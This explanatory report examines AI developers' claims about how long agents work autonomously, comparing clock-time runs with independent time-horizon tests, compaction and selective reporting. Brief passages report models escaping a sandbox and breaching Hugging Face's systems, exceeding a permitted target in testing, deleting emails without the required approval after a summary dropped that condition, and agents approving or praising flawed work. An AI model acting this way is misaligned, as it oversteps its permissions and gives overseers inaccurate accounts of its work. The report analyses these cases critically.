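# Developers' claims about how long AI models can work autonomously, and how to read them against independent tests

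## What do developers say about how long their models can work alone?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It takes a step with a tool such as a terminal or a web browser, reads the result and takes the next step, until it stops or its operator stops it. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI, which build some of the strongest models, have advertised how long their agents can run without a person stepping in. Their figures have risen from seven hours to "days". Independent evaluators also publish figures in hours, which can be far smaller for the same model.

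Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the standard example. When Anthropic released the model in September 2025, it reported work lasting more than 30 hours. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave the same model a time horizon of about two hours, meaning that it had roughly even odds of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours. Both figures can be right, despite differing by a factor of fifteen, because Anthropic counted how long the model ran and METR counted how long a person would need to do the work. The figures are now out of date, but people still confuse the two units. By late 2026, the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and Anthropic was reporting runs that lasted days.

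A claim about how long a model can work alone is always partly a claim about its scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory and restarts it when needed. Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, are both scaffolds. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). Every command an agent runs and every error message it reads uses some of that window. Edwards (2025), in *Anthropic says its new AI model "maintained focus" for 30 hours*, explained that agents had typically lost coherence over long sessions as errors accumulated and the window filled.

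### The claims of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and made the fairly modest claim, in *Introducing Claude 4*, that the model had "the ability to work continuously for several hours". The seven-hour figure came from a customer, the Japanese technology company Rakuten. According to Anthropic, Rakuten tested the model with an open-source refactor (reorganising code without changing what it does) "running independently for 7 hours with sustained performance". Rakuten's Yusuke Kaji put the figure at "nearly seven hours" in a customer comment that Anthropic published.

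This is the best documented of the 2025 claims because Anthropic later published a case study, *Rakuten accelerates development with Claude Code*. The case study does not name the model, but the customer, the duration and the kind of project all match. Kenta Naruse, a machine learning engineer at Rakuten, asked Claude Code to add a method for extracting activation vectors (the lists of numbers inside a neural network as it processes text) to vLLM, an open-source library that the case study puts at 12.5 million lines of code. That sounds more like building a feature than refactoring. Claude Code finished in a single seven-hour run, and its results matched those of a reference method with 99.9% numerical accuracy. Naruse wrote no code during the run and recalled that he "just provided occasional guidance."

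OpenAI made a similar seven-hour claim four months after Opus 4. *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (15 September 2025) says that in testing, the company saw GPT-5-Codex spend over seven hours on a single stretch of big, complicated work without help. The model revised its code and repaired whatever failed the tests, "ultimately delivering a successful implementation". OpenAI presented these long runs as part of a design in which the model works briefly on simple requests and longer on hard ones. When OpenAI's own employees used it, GPT-5-Codex used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5 on the lightest tenth of requests and spent about twice as long as GPT-5 on the heaviest tenth. The announcement also describes a refactoring task that changed 232 files and 3,541 lines in Gitea, an open-source project, but OpenAI gave this as a benchmark example and did not connect it with the seven-hour runs.

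Two weeks later, Anthropic made the 30-hour claim in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*. In a single sentence after a benchmark result, the company says it has observed the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours" on complicated work with many steps. Maintaining focus is a weaker claim than finishing, and Anthropic did not say there that the model had finished anything. Further down the announcement, an unnamed customer says the model handles "30+ hours of autonomous coding".

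Anthropic gave reporters more detail than it published. Hayden Field of The Verge reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 in latest bid for AI agents* (2025) that the model spent 30 hours building a chat application like Slack or Teams, produced about 11,000 lines of code, and stopped only when it had completed the task. Sholto Douglas, who led Anthropic's technical work on reinforcement learning, was probably describing the same test when he said at an event held by The Information that the company had used Claude to make a workplace chat app similar to Slack. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software*, reported that the run involved "minimal oversight" rather than none. Edwards, covering the release on the same day for Ars Technica, wrote that Anthropic had provided no specific details about the tasks.

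The public knows about the chat app and roughly how long its code was. Eleven thousand lines in 30 hours is about 370 lines an hour, which is slow for a language model that is only writing code. Most of the time must have gone into something else, such as testing, rewriting or waiting for tools. People outside Anthropic can't tell which without a log, and they also can't tell whether the app was any good.

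The last of the four claims is in OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), dated 19 November. The company reported that in internal evaluations it had observed the model "work on tasks for more than 24 hours". In the next sentence, OpenAI promises that the model will keep iterating, fix test failures "and ultimately deliver a successful result". That sentence is in the future tense and describes how the model behaves in general, so it is hard to read as a report on how the 24-hour sessions ended. OpenAI explained that such long sessions are possible because the model learned in training to shorten its own history whenever the context window was nearly full, a process called compaction, which lets it work across millions of tokens on one task. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to handle engineering tasks* pointed out that OpenAI shared no details of the workloads,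 much as Edwards had about Anthropic.

### From hours to days in 2026

In their 2026 release pages, developers are less specific about how long models can work and put more emphasis on speed. Launching Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic wrote that the two (one underlying model with different safeguards) "can work autonomously for longer than any previous Claude models", but gave no number of hours for that claim. The closest the page comes to a duration is its report that Mythos 5 did "over a week of largely autonomous work" in genomics research. The model assembled data on millions of cells from 138 animal species, then designed and trained a machine learning model to recognise cells that do the same job in distantly related organisms. Anthropic reported that this new model outperformed a recent one published in the journal *Science* at a hundredth of the size, "with only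 high-level human input".

The same page also presents a short run as a selling point. The payments company Stripe reported during early testing that Fable 5 had migrated a 50-million-line codebase in one day, a job that would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand. Anthropic made a similar comparison in September in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), reporting that one tester had finished a 680,000-line migration in less than a day, compared with weeks for an engineering team. These statements are closer to what METR measures than the 2025 ones were, because they include an estimate of the human time. But the estimates are the customers' own, and nobody did the migrations by hand to check them.

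Anthropic's claims moved from hours to days with Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. According to the product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company found in testing that the model "can run ambiguous engineering work for days" and coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand. A subagent is another copy of a model that does part of the job for the lead agent. Subagents make the clock time harder to interpret, because a thousand of them working for one day amount to more than two and a half years of machine work. The introduction to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also reports that, during testing, the models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, meaning they rewrote it in a form that a computer can check. This figure was impressive because the time was so short, unlike the 30 hours reported in September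 2025, which was impressive for its length.

Anthropic's guide for developers, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, is a useful counterweight to claims that models can work for days. It lists behaviours that developers may notice in the model, including ending a turn before the work is done. The list doesn't make clear how often this happens. Still, a model that can run for days can also stop early on an ordinary job, and a buyer will see both behaviours.

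The main text of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the release page for its September 2026 flagship, gives no run length. Neither does the company's page for business customers, also titled *GPT‑6 Astra*, which focuses on completing tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries. The only relevant durations on the release page are for OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a desktop computer. Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task in simulated timings, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. OpenAI reasonably counts the saved time as an improvement, which shows why a longer run is not in itself a sign of a better model.

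### What the developers disclosed

The table below summarizes the information about each run from the release and product pages, the Rakuten case study and the press reports. A dash means that none of these sources covers the point. "Token price only" means that the developer published the price per million tokens but not how many tokens the run used.

| Claim | Task | Attempts | Success rate | Interventions | Scaffold | Cost of the run | Can outsiders inspect the output? |
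|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, 7 hours | New method for the vLLM library | One run described | – (99.9% numerical match with a reference method) | "Occasional guidance", no count | Claude Code | Token price only | No code identified |
| GPT-5-Codex, more than 7 hours | "Large, complex tasks" | – | – | – | – (OpenAI recommends Codex) | Token price only | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more than 30 hours | Chat app of about 11,000 lines, as Field reported | – | – | "Minimal oversight", as Nolan reported | – | Token price only | No |
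| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, more than 24 hours | – | – | – | – | Apparently Codex, with compaction | – | No; OpenAI showed a shortened video of one refactor |
| Claude Mythos 5, over a week | Genomics data set and model | – | – | "High-level human input" | – | Token price only | Anthropic announced a later publication |
| Claude Fable 5.2, "days" | "Ambiguous engineering work" | – | – | – | Lead agent with up to more than a thousand subagents | Token price only | No |

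The most serious gap is in the column for success rates. A developer could write "we've observed" about a model that completes such a run nine times in ten or about one that did so once in fifty tries. Even Rakuten's single run, the fullest account of the six, shows that such a run is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would happen again.

Developers do sometimes report how often a model succeeds at a task. Anthropic wrote in its introduction to Opus 5.5 that it had asked the model to cut the load times of every page of a web application, and that the model succeeded 39 times out of 40. Anthropic didn't give a duration with this result. None of the long-run claims in the table includes a similar count, probably because a 30-hour run is expensive to repeat forty times and a launch announcement doesn't need the repetitions.

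The column on interventions shows human involvement in every run that anyone described, with occasional guidance in Rakuten's case and high-level input in the genomics project. The claims that suggest the most independence mostly include the least description. These few cases don't show that people steered all of the runs, but "independently" on a release page probably shouldn't be taken to mean that nobody gave the model any input.

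Anthropic itself later cast doubt on the early claims. *Working at the frontier*, its 2026 article about Rakuten's use of Fable 5, says that before this model, leaving an agent alone with a multi-hour task was "always a gamble". The article relies on Kaji, whose earlier comment about nearly seven hours of autonomous coding had helped to launch Opus 4. By then Anthropic was selling a newer model and had an obvious interest in making the older ones look bad. Still, the two statements fit together fairly well if the seven-hour run was a gamble that paid off.

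### Why the figure matters

Long runs appeal to buyers because nobody has to watch them. Axios' *Anthropic's latest Claude model can work for 30 hours on its own* said that a model has to sustain work on one task for hours before it can act as an agent, which many earlier models could not do. Nolan listed the commercial benefits as less oversight, lower costs on repetitive work, and perhaps fewer staff. In the Rakuten case study, Kaji said an engineer could have five tasks going at once by delegating four to Claude Code and working on the fifth. The Information described Douglas's chat app as reviving an old hope among chief information officers, who would like to build their own Slack instead of paying for the existing one.

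All of this depends on the run succeeding. Kaji explained in the later article that one mistaken assumption early in a job of five hours or a full day could waste the entire run, and that only a person checking in would catch it. A buyer therefore needs to know how often long runs fail and what a failed one costs. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, a job in which a thousand subagents each wrote a million tokens would cost $40,000, not counting anything the agents read.

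Developers' duration claims can't support a forecast, because the growth rate they imply changes sixfold depending on which anecdote is used as the starting point. Axios and Nolan both compared the 30 hours claimed for Sonnet 4.5 with the seven claimed for Opus 4 four months earlier, which implies a doubling about every two months. In the same article, Axios reported Anthropic's own, much slower rule of thumb, that every six months a new model could handle tasks twice as complex. The seven-hour starting point is also close to arbitrary, since Edwards noted that Anthropic had previously mentioned Claude 4 models playing Pokémon for over 24 hours. Starting from that run gives a doubling time of about a year. OpenAI's November claim of 24 hours doesn't extend the trend either, because it is lower than Anthropic's September figure.

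Regulators have a different reason to care about how long models work alone, which is that mistakes may go unnoticed during an unattended run. OpenAI acknowledged a similar concern when it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, writing that as the agent became more capable of long tasks, it was "increasingly important" for developers to review its work before using it. The worry had grown by September 2026, after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) during testing and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amelia Glaese, a research vice-president at OpenAI, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that as models do more on their own, "we have to be able to trust them more", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

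OpenAI based a test on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra in none. OpenAI also added automatic checks to Astra that can pause a task in ChatGPT or Codex until the user has reviewed an action, and that stop the task when a developer uses the model through OpenAI's API. A regulator would probably learn more from how often these checks are triggered during a long run, and who responds, than from the number of hours stated on the release page.

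## What does the length of a run measure?

Run length is the clock time for which an agent keeps working, while task length is the time a skilled person would need for the same job. Both are measured in hours, but no fixed rate converts one into the other. In the questions and answers accompanying *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says that a time horizon is not how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a successful run on a two-hour task usually takes much less than two hours.

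METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. Its 30-hour run therefore can't be counted as 120 hours of human work, even if agents are four times as fast as people, and something other than difficulty must account for most of the 30 hours. The gap is similar for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI had seen work for more than 24 hours. METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

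Horizons have grown a lot since those 2025 models. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR, in its November 2026 update, found frontier models completing tasks that take a human expert about a working week. Developers now advertise runs of "days", so the two kinds of figure are closer in size and probably easier to mix up.

### What keeps the clock running

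As a rough approximation, for a single agent:

run length = tokens written ÷ writing speed + time spent waiting for tools and people

Suppose two models each complete a programming task that takes a human expert four hours. Both generate 900,000 tokens, including reasoning and discarded drafts, and both wait 20 minutes for builds and tests. The only difference is that one generates tokens three times as fast as the other. A third model is as fast as the first but makes more mistakes, and has to do the whole job three times before the tests pass.

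| Model | Writing speed | Tokens written | Writing time | Builds and tests | Run length | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 150 per second | 900,000 | 1 h 40 min | 20 min | 2 h | 4 h |
| Slow | 50 per second | 900,000 | 5 h | 20 min | 5 h 20 min | 4 h |
| Fast but careless | 150 per second | 2,700,000 | 5 h | 1 h | 6 h | 4 h |

All three models did the same four-hour task. A developer could truthfully announce that the slow model had worked on its own for more than five hours, and could report an even longer run for the careless one. A model that never got the program working could run longer than all three if it kept going until somebody switched it off.

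Users can make the same model write more or less by changing its settings. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI introduced an "Extra High" reasoning setting that makes the model think for longer before answering, though it still recommended the medium setting for most tasks. In the announcement that contains the 24-hour figure, OpenAI also says the model used 30% fewer thinking tokens than its predecessor on a standard coding benchmark, with both at medium effort. Other things being equal, using fewer tokens makes runs shorter.

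Waiting can also take up much of a run. In an experiment at Anthropic, an engineer had one agent design web pages while a second opened each page in a browser, clicked through it and wrote a critique. A full run of five to fifteen rounds took up to four hours, partly because the second agent had to use the live page instead of grading a screenshot. A faster browser would have shortened the run without changing the designs.

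The length of a run also depends on its stopping rule. METR gives each agent a limit on tokens and time. Without such a limit, an agent normally stops when the model signals that it has finished, but a scaffold can override that. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) ran agents on PaperBench, a test of reproducing machine learning papers. Because agents tend to stop early on this test, the scaffold answered any message without a tool call with an instruction to take the next step and a reminder that plenty of time was left. An operator can keep a weak model running this way for as long as they can pay for it, but the extra hours may not raise the score much. Salle and colleagues stopped their runs at ten hours, citing an earlier finding by PaperBench's creators that scores mostly levelled off within the first hours of a 36-hour run.

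A total in hours also doesn't show how often a person intervened. Rakuten's engineer gave Claude Code "occasional guidance" during its seven-hour run. If that meant three evenly spaced comments, the longest stretch without help was 1 hour 45 minutes. Developers also have to decide whether to count the time an agent spends waiting for approval.

Writing the final code may take only a small part of a long run. Anthropic's 30-hour chat app works out to about 370 lines an hour. If a line averages ten tokens and the model writes 50 tokens a second (both rough guesses), it could have written the finished app in under 40 minutes, or about 2% of the run. The rest could have gone to careful testing and revision, which would be to the model's credit, or to failed attempts and slow tools. Lines per hour can't distinguish between these, and they don't measure the app's quality either, since good programmers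 often solve a problem with less code.

OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (Choi, 2026) describes a comparable run in more detail. Choi left GPT-5.3-Codex to build a design tool from an empty code repository. The agent ran for about 25 hours, used about 13 million tokens and produced about 30,000 lines, or 1,200 an hour. That is over three times the rate of the chat app, but the task was different and the model newer, so the comparison is weak evidence of which agent was more productive. If we again guess ten tokens per line, the finished code accounts for only about 2% of the tokens. Presumably most of the work was again reading files, running checks and repairing failures.

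### How compaction stretches a run

Compaction, which lets a run continue past the limit of one context window, works in roughly the same way in most coding scaffolds.

1. **The window fills.** Scaffolds typically act when the window is 90–95% full, according to Salle and colleagues. Some act earlier, because models tend to use information less well as their input grows.
2. **The model summarises its history.** The scaffold pauses the task and asks for a summary. The prompt in *RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to work with compaction, requests a handoff note "for another agent that will resume the original task", covering progress, key decisions, constraints and next steps.
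3. **A fresh window opens.** The scaffold puts the summary into an otherwise nearly empty window. In *RECAP*, it also carries over the original task prompt and the agent's latest action with its result. In the setup that Salle and colleagues tested, the model got only the summary, the system prompt and an instruction to continue.
4. **The agent carries on without the rest.** As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains, whatever the compaction discards no longer reaches the model in later steps. The agent can still re-read files that it saved to disk.

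When Salle and colleagues triggered compaction at 160,000 tokens, the two OpenAI models they tested went through the cycle 15 to 28 times per run on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same however often the scaffold shortened their history. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on PaperBench when compaction came at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it came at 260,000 or later.

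The summaries preserved instructions less well than scores. In another of the tests, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, which appeared only in the opening message. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth about two, even though constraints were explicitly requested in the summary prompt. Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 coding sessions with real users, where summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build but 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone. Their explanation is that an agent can recover the requirements from its own files, whereas a prohibition often exists only in the conversation.

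*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an agent cleaning up an inbox for a user who wanted to approve deletions. A summary of the agent's earlier context left out that condition and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user told the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without asking. A log of run length would record this as uninterrupted autonomous work.

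Poor summaries of earlier work can also make a run longer, so a model that takes better notes would finish sooner. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) points out that when a scaffold compresses recent work too heavily, the agent has to use more tokens and time to rediscover what it had just learned.

The engineer at Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind the 30-hour claim, showed "context anxiety", meaning that it started to wrap up work early as it approached what it treated as the limit of its context window. Compaction didn't stop this, so the scaffold had to clear the window completely and start a fresh agent with a written handoff. Anthropic hasn't described the scaffold for the chat app, but a run of that length may well have depended on similar restarts. The result could be called one 30-hour run or a series of shorter ones, but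 either way the model and scaffold produced it together.

### Work that splits into pieces

A job can also take many hours without being a long task in METR's sense. METR counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. Anyone could split the problems among 1,000 people or copies of a model, because no answer depends on another. METR's idea of a typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who knows what has already been tried.

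A chat app is probably somewhere in between. Its login page, channel list and message search are largely separate, though they have to share a database and work together. That separation would largely explain how a model with a two-hour horizon could build one in 30 hours.

Work that is split into pieces still needs to be checked. Suppose the app had fifteen independent pieces and the model got each one right half the time. It would get all fifteen right on the first attempt in about one of every 33,000 runs. If a test caught every failure and each new attempt had the same even chance, the agent would need two attempts per piece on average, so the run would take about twice as long as one with no failures. In practice, retrying helps less than this, because a model often fails the same task every time. Still, the example shows how a model with a modest horizon can complete a long run successfully,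 provided that the agent can tell when a piece is wrong.

Divisible work also raises the question of how to count hours when several agents work at once. OpenAI described a run in which an engineer had Codex use the programming language Rust to rewrite Bazel Diff, a tool for deciding which parts of a codebase to rebuild. Codex started subagents and a "watchdog" agent to keep the work in line with the requirements, and the run took about 12 hours. If four agents had worked the whole time, the total would be 48 agent-hours.

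When several agents work in parallel, the length of the run is the time elapsed on the clock. The sum of the agents' hours is a better guide to cost but a poor measure of endurance, because a thousand subagents working at once accumulate 30 agent-hours in less than two minutes. A developer who publishes the sum should say so. Clock time can also mislead, because adding agents can shorten a divisible job without making any of them more capable.

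### The longest run and the typical run

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic called its 24-hour or 30-hour runs typical. A developer's longest run depends on how many runs it makes. If one run in a thousand lasts a day, a team that launches 100 runs will probably never see one that long, while a team that launches 10,000 with the same model will see about ten and can advertise a day of autonomous work.

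Ordinary runs are much shorter. *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, a guide for developers, says most Codex tasks take minutes. Most requests are small and users want a quick answer, so short runs don't count against the model. But a buyer who expects every job to resemble the record will overestimate how long most jobs run.

A long run also doesn't imply a good result. The engineer at Anthropic asked a single agent to build a program for making retro video games. The result looked about right at first, but the characters in the game didn't respond to the controls. The engineer also found that agents tended to praise their own work confidently even when it was plainly mediocre, so an agent stopping because it thinks it has finished is weak evidence that the work is done. A later run with three agents, which built music production software in about four hours for $124, did much better. Even so, the agent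 checking the work reported after the first round that users couldn't move clips along the timeline, and after the second that the record button still didn't capture any sound.

More rounds didn't always improve the result, either. In the web design experiment, later versions were generally better, but the engineer regularly preferred one from the middle of the run to the last. Choi called the design tool built in the 25-hour run "real and testable" but not production-ready.

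### Why a long run still means something

Run length is still worth knowing, because a model that loses track of its work after an hour can't complete a task that needs ten hours of connected work, however well it handles each step. This was a serious limitation in early 2025. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) attributed agents' difficulties more to trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than to a lack of skill at single steps.

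Long runs are hard because the risk of failure accumulates with each step. An agent that makes a fatal mistake in one step out of a hundred has about a 0.004% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. Cutting the error rate to one in a thousand raises the chance to 37%. This calculation is too pessimistic because real agents can notice and repair many of their mistakes, but it suggests that a day of coherent work requires very reliable steps, good recovery or both. Claude models have become better at long runs. According to the Anthropic engineer, Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped showing the context anxiety seen in Sonnet 4.5, and with Opus 4.6 the building agent ran coherently for over two hours without needing the work divided into stages.

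There is also direct evidence that hard tasks need long runs. *More compute, more capability*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the number of tokens agents need for cybersecurity and software tasks rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. This holds even when counting only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. One simulated cyberattack would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could complete it when limited to fewer than 30 million tokens, so a model that stops working effectively after two million would fail.

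The token budget can therefore change an independent test result as well as the length of a run. AISI estimated that one recent model had an 80% chance of completing a cybersecurity task of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens, and one of about four hours with 50 million. The longer runs were useful there because the model solved more tasks with the extra tokens. But on HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps little where an agent can't check its own work.

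A 24-hour or 30-hour claim is strongest if the agent was still making progress near the end. A developer could support it by publishing how much of the job was complete and passing tests after each hour. Choi's setup makes this possible because Codex kept a running status file and ran checks after each milestone. With a log like that for the chat app, readers could see whether the agent got any more done between the tenth hour and the thirtieth.

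## How can release pages and customer testimonials mislead?

Anthropic and OpenAI didn't publish hour-by-hour logs with their 2025 claims, so buyers had to rely on release pages, a few customer quotations and press coverage. All of these tend to make an exceptional run look normal. The 2025 models are long out of date, since by November 2026 frontier models were completing tasks that take a person about a working week. But developers still announce long runs in much the same way, so the 2025 pages are worth reading closely.

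### Two release pages

Anthropic's page for Claude Sonnet 4.5 says the model is state-of-the-art on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of 500 separate programming tasks from real projects. The next sentence begins "Practically speaking" and says that Anthropic has observed the model staying focused for more than 30 hours. That phrase makes the 30 hours sound like what the benchmark score means in practice, but the score is the share of tasks a model solves and doesn't measure how long it can keep working. Other laboratories can rerun the benchmark to check the score, but nobody outside Anthropic can check the 30 hours, because the company didn't publish the task or explain how it decided that the model was still focused.

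Anthropic announced a memory tool and a context editing feature on the same page, and said they let agents "run even longer". A reader can't tell whether the 30-hour run depended on these tools, or whether customers could expect similar results without them.

An Anthropic engineer was more candid in a later engineering post, writing that applications from earlier scaffolds, at least one of which ran on Sonnet 4.5, tended to look good at first but prove buggy in use. In early attempts to have Claude check finished work, it would find a real problem, convince itself the problem didn't matter, and approve the work. People who build agents read posts like this one, but most buyers and reporters probably read only the release page.

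OpenAI's page for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max puts its observation of the model working for 24 hours between general statements that it "can work independently for hours at a time" and will "ultimately deliver a successful result". A quick reader could conclude that the model worked for a day and succeeded, which OpenAI didn't write.

The benchmark results at the bottom of the page show that the model doesn't always succeed, despite the promise that it "ultimately" will. With compaction on and reasoning effort at its highest setting, the model scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 58.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work in a command-line terminal. It therefore failed about two in five of the terminal tasks, though each presumably needed far less than a day.

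A video beside these statements shows the model refactoring the open-source code of Codex's command-line tool. OpenAI discloses in the caption that it trimmed the video and sped it up for clarity. Editing a long session is reasonable, but the cuts could have removed details a viewer needs to judge autonomy, such as long pauses, abandoned attempts and messages from a person. OpenAI also doesn't give the length of the original session, so the video isn't evidence for the 24-hour claim.

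### Who gets quoted

Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 page includes 13 comments from "early customers", all favourable. The archived page doesn't name the speakers, but Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 Can Code Autonomously for 30+ Hours*, identified the speaker of the best-known comment as Sean Ward, chief executive and co-founder of iGent AI. Ward said the model "handles 30+ hours of autonomous coding" and lets iGent's engineers do months of architectural work in much less time.

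Ward didn't name a task, say how many runs there were or describe the results. The 30 hours are probably clock time, because Anthropic uses the same number in that sense higher up the page. That isn't certain, though, since Ward's sentence also measures the architectural work in months of human effort. Ward's figure may independently confirm Anthropic's, but Anthropic didn't explain whether the two came from separate runs.

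A company can only supply a comment for launch day if it had the model before launch, and the developer decides who gets early access. The design company Canva, which has a comment on the page, was a beta tester, according to Slashdot's *New Claude Model Runs 30-Hour Marathon To Create 11,000-Line Slack Clone*, a summary of Field's story. Many of the early customers, including iGent, Cursor, GitHub and Cognition, had also featured in Anthropic's announcement of Claude 4 four months earlier, where iGent reported that Sonnet 4 had cut its codebase navigation errors from 20% to near zero. A customer disappointed by Claude 4 would have been less likely to test the next model early, and even less likely to appear on its release page.

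The developer then chooses which comments to publish, and none of the 13 mentions a failed run. A company can be expected to leave out failures, so their absence from the page is not evidence that they were rare.

Some of the customers quoted also have their own products to sell. Cognition says Sonnet 4.5 lets Devin, its coding agent, "run longer, handle harder tasks, and deliver production-ready code", which advertises Devin as much as Claude. Canva mentions its 240 million users. If iGent's own product runs on Claude, as its two testimonials suggest, then Ward also had a product to sell. The comments may still be true, and a company whose product depends on a model has probably tested it harder than most, but it has little reason to tell its own customers where the model falls short.

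Rakuten gave a much better testimonial, with a named engineer and a described task, but some of the details changed as Anthropic reused them. The customer comment that Anthropic published with Opus 4 said "nearly seven hours", which became seven hours in the case study. That rounding is harmless, but the change to the accuracy figure is misleading. Anthropic's list of key results presents a 99.9% numerical match with a reference method as "99.9% accuracy on complex code modifications". A busy reader would think Claude Code gets 999 out of 1,000 difficult changes right, when the figure comes from one piece of software.

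Rakuten's corporate website carries almost the same text as Anthropic's case study, including the list of key results, so finding the story on both sites doesn't make it more reliable. Anthropic has continued to use Rakuten as a showcase customer, for example in a 2026 article about Rakuten's use of Fable 5.

### The best of 50 runs

Reporting only selected runs can greatly mislead readers even if nobody lies. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance each hour of making a mistake it can't repair. The chance that a run is still on track after *t* hours is then 0.8^*t*, so half of all runs will have gone wrong after about three hours.

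Now suppose that early customers start 50 runs between them and the developer reports the longest good one. The chance that at least one of *N* runs lasts for *t* hours is

1 − (1 − 0.8^*t*)^*N*

If a model's typical run goes wrong after three hours, a developer that tries 50 runs has a roughly even chance of seeing at least one last about 19 hours. The developer could then truthfully announce that it had observed the model working for 19 hours. A customer who bought the model because of that announcement would have about a one-in-70 chance of matching it in a single run.

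| Runs started | Typical run | Typical longest run | Chance that a new run lasts as long as the longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 h | 12 h | 1 in 15 |
| 50 | 3 h | 19 h | 1 in 70 |
| 500 | 3 h | 30 h | 1 in 800 |

The model is the same in every row. A developer who gave it to more testers would see the record run rise from 12 hours to 30 without any improvement in the model. Part of the rise in advertised run lengths could therefore reflect more people testing the models.

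Real runs are less uniform than this. Some projects are much easier to keep on track than others, so a developer can select the project as well as the run. A model that has worked for ten hours without failing may be on an easy project, and is then likely to get through the eleventh. There is no evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI picked its figure from 50 runs, or from any other number, but readers can't tell which row of the table applies without knowing how many runs there were.

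### How the press retold the claims

Anthropic said it had "observed" the 30 hours of work, but the press soon reported this as a standing ability. Axios wrote that the new Claude "can work for 30 hours or more on its own". The Decoder went further in the headline of *Claude Sonnet 4.5 is designed to tackle coding tasks*, presenting the model as designed for runs of more than 30 hours.

Tom's Guide's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 can code for 30 hours straight* attributed the figure to internal testing. It also said the model had maintained its performance, but Anthropic's release page mentions only focus. The article called the 30 hours "nearly a full work week of nonstop AI effort", which treats the time the model ran as if it were the time a person would need for the same work.

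The outlets also differed on where the number came from. Crouse used Ward's comment about iGent, while Field described a chat app. Maginative's *Anthropic Says Claude Sonnet 4.5 Is the World's Best Coding Model* credited Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer. Someone who read all this coverage could easily have counted three or four confirmations of what may have been a single run.

OpenAI's claim changed in a similar way. The company had written that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was seen to "work on tasks" for more than 24 hours, but VentureBeat wrote that OpenAI had observed the model "complete tasks lasting more than 24 hours". VentureBeat thus reported that the model had finished these tasks, whereas OpenAI had promised successful results only in general terms. Six months earlier, VentureBeat's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4 can code for 7 hours straight* had concluded from a single project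 at Rakuten that AI systems could handle complex software projects "from conception to completion".

The most misleading part of the coverage was the comparison with Opus 4, which mistook the length of one job for the model's limit. Axios, Tom's Guide and Slashdot all compared Sonnet 4.5's 30 hours with the earlier model's seven. Nolan wrote that Opus 4 "could operate autonomously for only seven hours", and Maginative said it managed about seven hours "before losing the plot". But according to the case study, the run at Rakuten ended after seven hours because Claude Code had finished the whole job.

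Field reported that the chat app run also ended when the job was done. The seven-hour and 30-hour figures therefore come from different jobs, set by different companies and possibly run with different scaffolds. A faster model might have done Rakuten's job in three hours and looked worse. Finding out how much better Sonnet 4.5 was would have required giving both models the same long tasks several times and counting the successes.

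Anthropic didn't make the seven-hour comparison on its release page. Many outlets published it on the same day, so it may have come up in briefings, but reporters could just as well have remembered the May figure. Crouse was unusual in including a sceptical analyst, Arun Chandrasekaran of the research firm Gartner. He called the model's improvements in coding, finance and cybersecurity "incremental" but credited Anthropic with significant additions in memory, coordination between agents and autonomy.

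### What US advertising guidance requires

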